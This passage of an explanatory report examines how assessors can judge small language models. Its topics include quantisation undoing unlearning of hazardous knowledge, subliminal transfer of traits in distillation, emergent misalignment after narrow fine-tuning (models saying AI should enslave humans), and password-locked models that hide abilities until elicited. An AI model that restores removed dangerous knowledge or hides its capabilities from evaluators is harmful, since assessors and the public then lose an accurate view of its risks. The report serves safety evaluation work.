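where the effective parameters are the number that a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need for the same test results. (This has nothing to do with the "effective" parameters in Google's names for Gemma models.) Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters reached about 3, which means that it performed like a reference model with 27 billion.

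In the first analysis, of 29 open models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a more recent estimate of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given set of test results falls tenfold in slightly less than a year, so published size thresholds go out of date quickly.

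The trend is weaker evidence about any particular ability, because it follows the best model at each date on five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and an average can improve while some skills barely change. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers include test-like material in pretraining, which inflates the scores. Much of the rise in density comes from training on more and better text. The first Llama models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Shrinking a big model does not usually increase its density. Of the pruned and distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent.

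### How much a small model can store

A fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, however the model is trained. To measure the limit, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them as accurately as it did.

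The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, if each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that Morris and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits, for GPT-type models. That study measured memorisation of the training data, as distinct from generalisation, so the two figures need not agree.

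Two bits per parameter is enough to store a lot of knowledge. Each invented birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so it takes about 16 bits. A model with a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, enough for 125 million such dates if it stored nothing else, not even the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

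Models trained on web text will hold less useful knowledge than this. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training. Adding a marker to the useful passages, much as a web address identifies an article from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model would hold 2.8 billion bits instead of 8 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantisation method, and others may reduce capacity less.

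Facts take up so much room because each one needs its own storage. A model can't work out when one university opened from knowing when another did. A procedure takes less room because one rule covers any number of cases. A table of the sums of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers would take nearly 9 million bits. The addition method children learn at school needs only 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and a possible carry, and it works for numbers of any length. When a model replaces a table with a rule like this, it saves space and gains an ability.

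Li tested whether the two kinds of ability develop differently, using 1,400 questions about facts that range from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did hardly better than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured increase was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So small models are quickly getting better at reasoning and following instructions, while their knowledge of obscure facts stays about the same.

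This is one researcher's preprint, and a model's refusals can make it look more ignorant than it is. The division between facts and procedures is also not clean. MMLU, one of the benchmarks behind the densing law, tests a good deal of knowledge. Small models' scores on it probably improve because it asks for textbook material, which appears often in the training data and which the models have room to store.

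A mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number active at a time. The total was the better predictor in Li's data, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model of the same total size, although the 32-expert model used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. An assessor who counts only the larger Gemma 4 model's 3.8 billion active parameters, and not the other 21 billion, will probably underestimate what it knows.

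The storage limit gives assessors some reason to expect small models to lack most obscure facts, but assessors cannot use it to predict which ones. A 5,000-word set of instructions would need only 100,000 bits even at 20 bits per word, which is 0.005% of the capacity of a model with a billion parameters. If a small model lacks such a text, the reason is more likely that the text appeared too rarely in training than that the model had no room for it, and anyone who fine-tunes the model on the text can supply the missing repetitions.

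## What survives shrinking and specialising

Most methods of making a small model start with an existing one. A model made by quantising, pruning, distilling or fine-tuning another model is a derived model, and assessors will often have test results for its parent. How far those results apply to the derived model depends on the method. Some methods preserve nearly all of the parent's abilities, including ones its developer tried to remove, while others lose some of them.

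### Quantisation

A quantised model usually keeps its parent's abilities, somewhat weakened. PrismML's Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026, is an extreme case. It averages 1.125 bits per weight, which is enough for each weight's sign and little more (for example, a 16-bit scaling factor for every 128 weights). In the company's own tests, it still kept about 90% of its parent's benchmark performance.

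The 90% is an average, and Bonsai lost more on some benchmarks than on others. In principle, an average loss of a tenth over ten benchmarks could mean nine unchanged scores and one that fell to zero. So an assessor can't estimate Bonsai's score on a dangerous task by multiplying the parent's score by 0.9.

Academic researchers have also found uneven losses at 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorised the Harry Potter novels. It scored the model's output from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched the correct text. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the score from 99.8 to 85.3 for continuing passages from the books and from 59.4 to 36.8 for answering questions about them. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) ran the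 same benchmark and measured smaller losses, from 99.7 to 94.0 for continuing passages and from 47.1 to 38.1 for answering questions. In both cases, the model's ability to quote the books survived better than its ability to answer questions about them.

### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Rounding can also undo earlier training. Developers who want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material from a finished model use unlearning, which is further training that aims to make the model forget it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, so that the model's penalty for predicting the unwanted text goes up. On its own, this ruins the model. Developers therefore usually add a term that protects its performance on text they want to keep:

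total loss = forgetting loss + α × retention loss

The constant α sets how much weight the retention term gets.

Zhang and colleagues tested four unlearning methods that include a retention term. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Quantising the models to 4 bits raised this to 83%.

In one case, unlearning cut the score for quoting Harry Potter from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits raised it to 75.6, which is 89% of what the original model scores at 4 bits. The score on related material the model was supposed to keep also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, so rounding had repaired the damage done by unlearning too. Rounding to 8 bits did not bring the passages back. In a parallel test on news articles, two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, which adjust the rounding using sample text, gave almost the same results as plain rounding. Unlearning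 by gradient ascent without a retention term did withstand quantisation, but that model scored zero on everything, including the material it should have kept.

The explanation lies in how rounding works. For weights stored in N bits, Zhang and colleagues give the distance between neighbouring values as

Δ = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

and each weight w becomes Δ × round(w/Δ). Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. At 4 bits, Δ is 1/8, or 0.125. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.37 to 0.39, the two values are 2.96 and 3.12 steps from zero. Both round to 3 steps, which is 0.375, and the effect of unlearning on this weight is gone. At 8 bits, Δ is 1/128, so the old weight rounds to 47 steps (about 0.367) and the new one to 50 (about 0.391). They stay apart.

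Unlearning typically changes weights very little, because developers want to preserve the rest of the model. The learning rate controls the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less. The peak rate in the original training of Llama 3 8B was 0.0003.

A change smaller than the rounding step Δ can still survive if the weight lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if Δ is 0.125, 0.43 rounds to 0.375 but 0.44 rounds to 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of size d alters the rounded value with probability d/Δ. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the weight changes in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after unlearning. The 4-bit step was 0.268, the largest change was about a sixteenth of that, and the average change was about 0.00003. A change of average size would therefore alter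 the rounded value with a probability of roughly 1 in 9,000. This fits the paper's finding that over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

The same reasoning works less well at 8 bits. The step would be about 0.017, still more than 500 times the average change, so nearly all the changes should vanish. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit models kept their unlearning. One likely reason is that practical methods calculate a separate step for each small group of weights, which makes most steps finer than Mishra and Mehreen's. The few weights that do cross a boundary also move by a full step, which partly makes up for the many that don't move. Assessors can't calculate from the number of bits alone whether the forgotten material will return, so they have to test at the precision users will run. Zhang and colleagues left out 2-bit models because these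 perform too poorly, so their results don't cover anything as heavily compressed as Bonsai.

### Unlearning that resists rounding

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the weights, but only in the parts of the network most involved in producing the unwanted text. The material then mostly stayed forgotten at 4 bits, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and one model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

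Mishra and Mehreen instead train the model until its output scores on the unwanted text differ from the original scores by at least half a rounding step. They report that forgetting then survives 4-bit quantisation. Their claim that this margin guarantees weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries does not follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in output.

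Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, first locate the layers that matter most for recalling facts. They add noise to the input so that the model gets a fact wrong, then restore the original activity of one component at a time and measure how much of the right answer returns. They then retrain a few of these layers so that their internal response to the unwanted text points in a new direction, filtering each update to remove most of the part that would change the model's response to text it should keep.

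WMDP is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 74.2% to 28.4% on the biology questions after unlearning, and then to 26.7% after quantisation to 4 bits. Its general-knowledge score fell from 73.0% to 68.9% after unlearning and to 65.1% after quantisation, so quantisation weakened the model without bringing back the hazardous knowledge.

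Di Gennaro and colleagues' method, MASC, goes through the unwanted text token by token and compares the model's score for the real next token with its scores for the likeliest alternatives. It trains the model only where the real token still scores clearly higher, and stops once few such places remain. This limits the probability of verbatim copying. If the real token has a probability of at most ρ at m positions in a passage, the probability of reproducing the whole passage is at most ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.5 and m = 90, that is less than 1 in 10²⁶. The limit applies only to the exact wording, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model could still paraphrase instructions for making a poison, which would also be dangerous.

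The next table compares methods on the Harry Potter benchmark. The figures in the first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for MASC and two earlier methods, SimNPO and RMU, come from Di Gennaro and colleagues.

| Model | Quoting, full precision | Quoting, 4 bits | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
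| Gradient ascent with a retention term | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| KUDA | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

KUDA, MASC and the older RMU all hold up well under rounding. RMU and KUDA both disrupt the model's internal response in a few selected layers, which may concentrate the changes enough for them to survive.

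MASC did less well on news articles. Quantising the model to 4 bits raised its score on questions about the forgotten articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model that never trained on them. But MASC had also reduced the model's score on news it was supposed to remember, from 54.9 to 23.1, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage. The KUDA and MASC results come from the methods' own developers, and a model that resists quantisation might still regain the knowledge through further training aimed at restoring it.

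### Pruning and the difficulty of cutting out one skill

Pruning looks like a more direct way to control what a model can do. A developer who wants a small programming model could estimate how much each component of a large model contributes to predicting code, and delete those that contribute least. This would remove the unwanted skills if every skill had its own components.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, found that skills are often not localised in this way. Different skills share components, so removing one skill damages others, and preserving one preserves parts of others. In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons where each skill uses a random fifth, an unwanted skill would use 2,000. If the developer wants to keep ten other skills, the chance that none of them uses a given neuron is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so only about 215 of the 2,000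 neurons could be removed without affecting any of the ten. Real skills don't use neurons at random, but the example shows why sharing makes it difficult to remove one skill without damaging others.

Michaud and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty that pushes the wanted skill into a limited set of components while the model unlearns the rest. Pruning could then produce better narrow models than distillation. A developer can therefore narrow a model on purpose, but shrinking a model by pruning does not by itself make it narrow. The further training that usually follows pruning may also restore skills whose components were only partly removed.

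Michaud and colleagues found that training a small model from scratch on only the intended task, which might otherwise avoid the problem, can fail when a skill builds on simpler ones. In an artificial task, networks had to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even. The harder problems combined the positions from several easier ones, and networks learned them far more readily when the training data also included the easier problems. A developer may therefore need broad data to get even a narrow skill, and the model will then have other skills too.

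### What a student learns from its teacher

A distilled student model picks up the abilities and habits that its teacher's outputs show, whether or not the developer wanted them. It may also pick up ones that never appear in those outputs, depending on whether the student and teacher started from the same weights.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

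The mathematics shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with parameters θ₀, and training moves the teacher a small distance Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. (This Δ has nothing to do with the rounding step.) For some input, let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the step size. The product of this change with Δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

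Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but it covers only a small step. It also fails if the two models start from different parameters, because each then has its own J.

Abilities can also pass this way. In another of their experiments, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then trained only on images of random noise, learning to match those of the first network's outputs that did not stand for any digit. The student still classified more than half of the real digits correctly.

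A large teacher and a much smaller student normally can't share starting weights, so the usual way of distilling a small model probably avoids this effect. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a small model on text written by another version of the same model. A student made by pruning its teacher may fall in between, since it keeps some of the teacher's weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite situation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. It behaved as though it lacked the ability, but it could quickly relearn it because its weights still held most of what it needed. They then trained a student with random starting weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The student learned to behave like the unlearned model without acquiring its hidden ability.

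Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried using a noised copy of the unlearned model as the student. More noise removed the ability more thoroughly but required more training to repair the rest of the model. At the strongest setting, this matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. Their main comparisons used artificial language and arithmetic tasks, with further tests on WMDP. The method also depends on reliably suppressing the ability in the teacher, because the student can learn it if it appears in the training data the teacher produces.

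Developers can also use distillation to add a safety behaviour on purpose. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data strongly emphasised safety, as the teacher for ordinary models. The student writes its own response to a safety-related prompt, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This worked even with students from a different family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The training text is directly about safety, so the transfer does not depend on shared weights, unlike in the owl example.

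The transferred behaviour was also fairly durable. After Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on school mathematics problems, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model that had only had ordinary safety training. The student acquired the teacher's cautious behaviour without becoming as weak, averaging 48% on tests of general ability compared with the teacher's 27%.

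### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one job usually leaves most of its other skills in place, because nothing in the training rewards losing them. A common technique called LoRA keeps the original weights unchanged and trains only a pair of small matrices added alongside each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, a pair with an inner dimension of 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Removing the added matrices restores the original general-purpose model.

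Fine-tuning can still weaken skills if the developer trains long enough on narrow data, and it can add knowledge that the parent lacked. But when a company turns a general model into a mail assistant, the assessor should assume that the assistant can still write programs unless tests show otherwise. Tests of the parent's abilities are therefore useful for judging the assistant, much more so than tests of the parent's behaviour. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, training on the mathematics problems made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though the problems contained nothing harmful.

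Narrow training can change behaviour far more than this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. "Emergent" in the title means that nobody had trained this behaviour directly, not that it appears only in large models.

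In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated open-ended questions were then misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed harmful aims or values. The rate was about 8% for the half-billion-parameter model. In a larger model, training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause the effect.

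In these experiments, fine-tuning changed the models' tendencies. The models could already write a sentence in favour of enslaving people, but after fine-tuning they did so without being asked. Such a change can considerably increase the risk from an existing ability. A mail assistant that can send messages is much more dangerous if training on poor customer advice has also made it inclined to deceive people. A company that adapts a small model might check only that the model's answers about the company's products have improved, and never ask the unrelated questions that would reveal the problem.

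### Removing knowledge before training

All these routes start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better never to teach the model that knowledge. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without text that could help someone make biological weapons. To filter so much text efficiently, they used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents and a trained classifier to decide which to remove.

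The filtered models contained much less knowledge about dangerous biology but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. Quantisation could not restore the missing knowledge as it does unlearned knowledge, because no earlier version of the weights contained it.

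When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed facts but left the models able to read and reason about technical text. Someone with one dangerous document may be able to fit it in the prompt, without retraining the model on a whole field. A search tool could also supply the document, and developers increasingly give such tools to models on phones. A filtered model's low score on a closed-book test would therefore underestimate what it can do on a phone with internet access.

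According to Shang and colleagues, SafeLM's developers rewrote many unsafe documents instead of deleting them. Moderately unsafe ones became safer text with more context, and the worst became educational articles or dialogues in which the assistant refuses. A model trained this way still learns about dangerous subjects, but it also learns a strong habit of handling them carefully. Rewriting is therefore a safeguard on the model's tendencies, whereas the deletions in *Deep Ignorance* limit capability.

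Like safety tests, both approaches cover only the dangers someone has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues could remove text about biological weapons because they knew to look for it.

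## Latent ability and the effort needed to reveal it

Tests can also miss a danger the assessor anticipated. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found a way to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. An ability is latent if ordinary prompting does not reveal it but modest further effort does.

### What "cannot" means

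*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. Showing that a model lacks a capability in this sense is hard, because someone may later find a better prompt.

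This definition suits a model that runs on its provider's servers, where users can do little except write prompts. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it leaves out what people can do with the weights. For an open-weight model, it makes more sense to define capability relative to a budget B, which covers the money, computing power, data and skill that someone can spend on elicitation:

C(B) = the highest success rate that any method costing no more than B can achieve

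A bigger budget can't lower C(B), since nobody has to use all of it. A test tries only a few methods, so its result is a lower bound on C(B), apart from chance variation. A finding that a model cannot do a task therefore shows only that the model did not do it with the effort the testers made. A company with a computing cluster may be able to get a model to do a task when a hobbyist with a laptop could not.

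### Better prompts and more attempts

The easiest way to get more out of a model is to change the prompt, though no single prompt is best for every task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model (one that has had only pretraining), describes how much scores depend on the worked examples in the prompt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, longer worked solutions generally raised scores, though individual models responded differently. On harder problems, worked examples can keep the model's own reasoning too short, so the developers leave them out.

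The next step is to repeat the same prompt, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random and can give different answers. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, using the same formula as for repeated training runs. An assessor who makes only ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success.

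Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can't be calculated from an average success rate alone. A model that averages 2% on a test might have a 2% chance on every question, so 100 attempts at each would solve 87% of them. Or it might always solve 2% of the questions and never solve the rest, so 100 attempts at each would still solve only 2%. An assessor has to repeat each question to find out which is the case.

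Extra attempts help only someone who can tell which ones succeeded. A programmer can run each program against a set of tests, and a burglar can try each guessed code on the lock. But if 2% of a model's answers are correct, someone who asks for a chemical procedure and can't tell a good answer from a bad one has a 2% chance of picking a good one, however many the model writes. An imperfect checker helps only partly. If it accepts every correct answer and 2% of the incorrect ones, then out of 100 answers it will accept about two good ones and two bad ones.

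### Longer reasoning and guided search

A model can also do better if it writes out more reasoning before it answers. Developers usually have to train it to do this well, but afterwards the user only has to generate the extra tokens. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model with ordinary training in mathematics solved 4 problems, while the one distilled on 800,000 samples of long reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved 19.

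Software can add more computation by steering the model as it works. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that this could make a small model outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

Liu and colleagues extended the idea, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. In beam search, one of their methods, the small model generates several first steps, the reward model selects the best ones, and the small model continues from those until it reaches an answer. The table shows MATH-500 results in per cent, with each model's best search strategy in the last column.

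| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 71.4 with one answer per problem. The 3-billion-parameter model beat that score. The 1-billion-parameter model also beat it, scoring 72.2, when Liu and colleagues raised the search budget to 512, but the difference was only four problems out of 500. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no checker, also helped the small models considerably.

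These comparisons favour the small models in several ways. The large model had one attempt and no search. The small models were paired with scorers that had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and special training in mathematics, so the results reflect the ability of both models together. A phone could not hold the largest scorer, but a 7-billion-parameter scorer raised Qwen2.5 7B to 88.0, only 3 points below its result with the 72-billion-parameter scorer. The search is also slow for a phone. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about 72% as much computation as running the 405-billion-parameter model once.

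The advantage was also less clear on harder problems. On AIME, the 3-billion-parameter model solved nine problems and the 405-billion-parameter model solved seven, too small a difference to mean much. The 1-billion-parameter model solved only three, even with the larger search budget. Liu and colleagues found that pass@k on AIME rose a lot with more attempts while the search results improved only moderately, so the models often produced a right answer that the scorer did not select. One task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With one scorer, the search ended at 660, which contains sixes, and with another it reached the correct answer, 2220. Both final answers scored 0.81.

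Guided search is one kind of scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task and checks its output. Other scaffolds let a model run programs or look things up on the web, and some use small models to search code for security flaws. A scaffold can make up for weaknesses in arithmetic, memory or planning without changing the model's weights. An assessor who tests only the model without a scaffold will miss these gains.

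### Fine-tuning and deliberately hidden abilities

Fine-tuning needs access to the weights and suitable training data. To find out how well it brings out latent abilities, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training models with 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden performance on programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU without using the password.

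Good demonstrations worked best. On tasks requiring long answers, fine-tuning on a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject also recovered performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level, however many examples they received. This matters when an assessor tests for an ability that no available person or model can demonstrate well. Demonstrations from subjects other than the locked ones were not very effective either.

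When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning. The model generated answers, a checker marked them right or wrong, and training made answers like the correct ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem correctly, so there was little to reward. A model that imitated random text never improved.

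Tiny networks that the researchers trained on the password rule from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. Real latent abilities may be harder to find than these. The researchers had first trained most of the models to be good at the task, which probably made the hidden ability easier to reveal than one that nobody had deliberately strengthened.

*Activation Flow* (2026) describes a way to unlock such models without fine-tuning. The method leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, six locked models answered an average of 5% correctly. With 40 correctly labelled questions, the method raised this to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for models of the same kind without a lock. Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 5% is a warning,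 because a model that chooses among the options is very unlikely to be wrong that often unless it has some information about which answers are right.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, which can raise scores dramatically. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If the second view is right, an assessor can learn a lot about what a model could do after further training by sampling from it many times beforehand.

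Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version.

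In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but that it loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new from the teacher.

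With enough attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one mathematics test, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Programming results are further evidence against luck, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

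In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to a whole answer x, their method tries to draw answers with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α = 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. The program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. It repeats this as the answer grows. The method doesn't require any information about which answers are correct.

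The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent. Low temperature is a standard setting that raises the chance of picking tokens that are already likely at each step, without taking the whole answer into account.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
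| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points the method gained in mathematics, so an assessor who left the temperature at its usual value would have seriously underestimated the model. The full method adds only about 6 more points and generates nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal answer. Karan and Du's most striking result, a lead of almost 60 points over reinforcement learning in programming, comes from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. It is less impressive than it sounds because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at programming and hardly improved its mathematics.

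Research continues on both sides of the question. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) builds on Karan and Du's method by using the model's uncertainty to guide sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum. This is plausible because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from, whereas easier problems can teach it the steps it needs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in larger runs would surpass the base model.

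The training runs that Yue and colleagues studied mostly made existing successes more frequent. An assessor who sees a base model succeed at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts should therefore expect that someone could train it to succeed much more often. But seeing no successes does not rule out that longer or better-designed training could produce them.

### How much information the training supplies

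If an ability counts as latent whenever further effort brings it out, then arguably every model has every ability. Even a network of random numbers can learn to program if it is large enough and gets enough training. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even randomly sampled tokens would include a correct solution. The chance of drawing a particular 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ per attempt.

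Stating the budget keeps the definition from becoming empty, since nobody can afford 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. But it does not separate bringing out an ability from teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to do this by measuring how much useful information a model absorbs in training. They add up the model's penalty on each of n training examples just before it learns from that example, then subtract what the finished model would pay on n new examples of the same kind:

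excess description length = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer to example i, before training on it) − n × (finished model's average penalty on new examples)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model only has to learn what kind of answer the questions call for, and reaches 0.1 bits after five examples. Its total loss above that final level is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The second has to learn the subject and improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its total is about 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 bits. An assessor who compared only the scores before and after training could not tell the two models apart. Memorising random answers adds almost nothing to the total, because it doesn't help with new questions.

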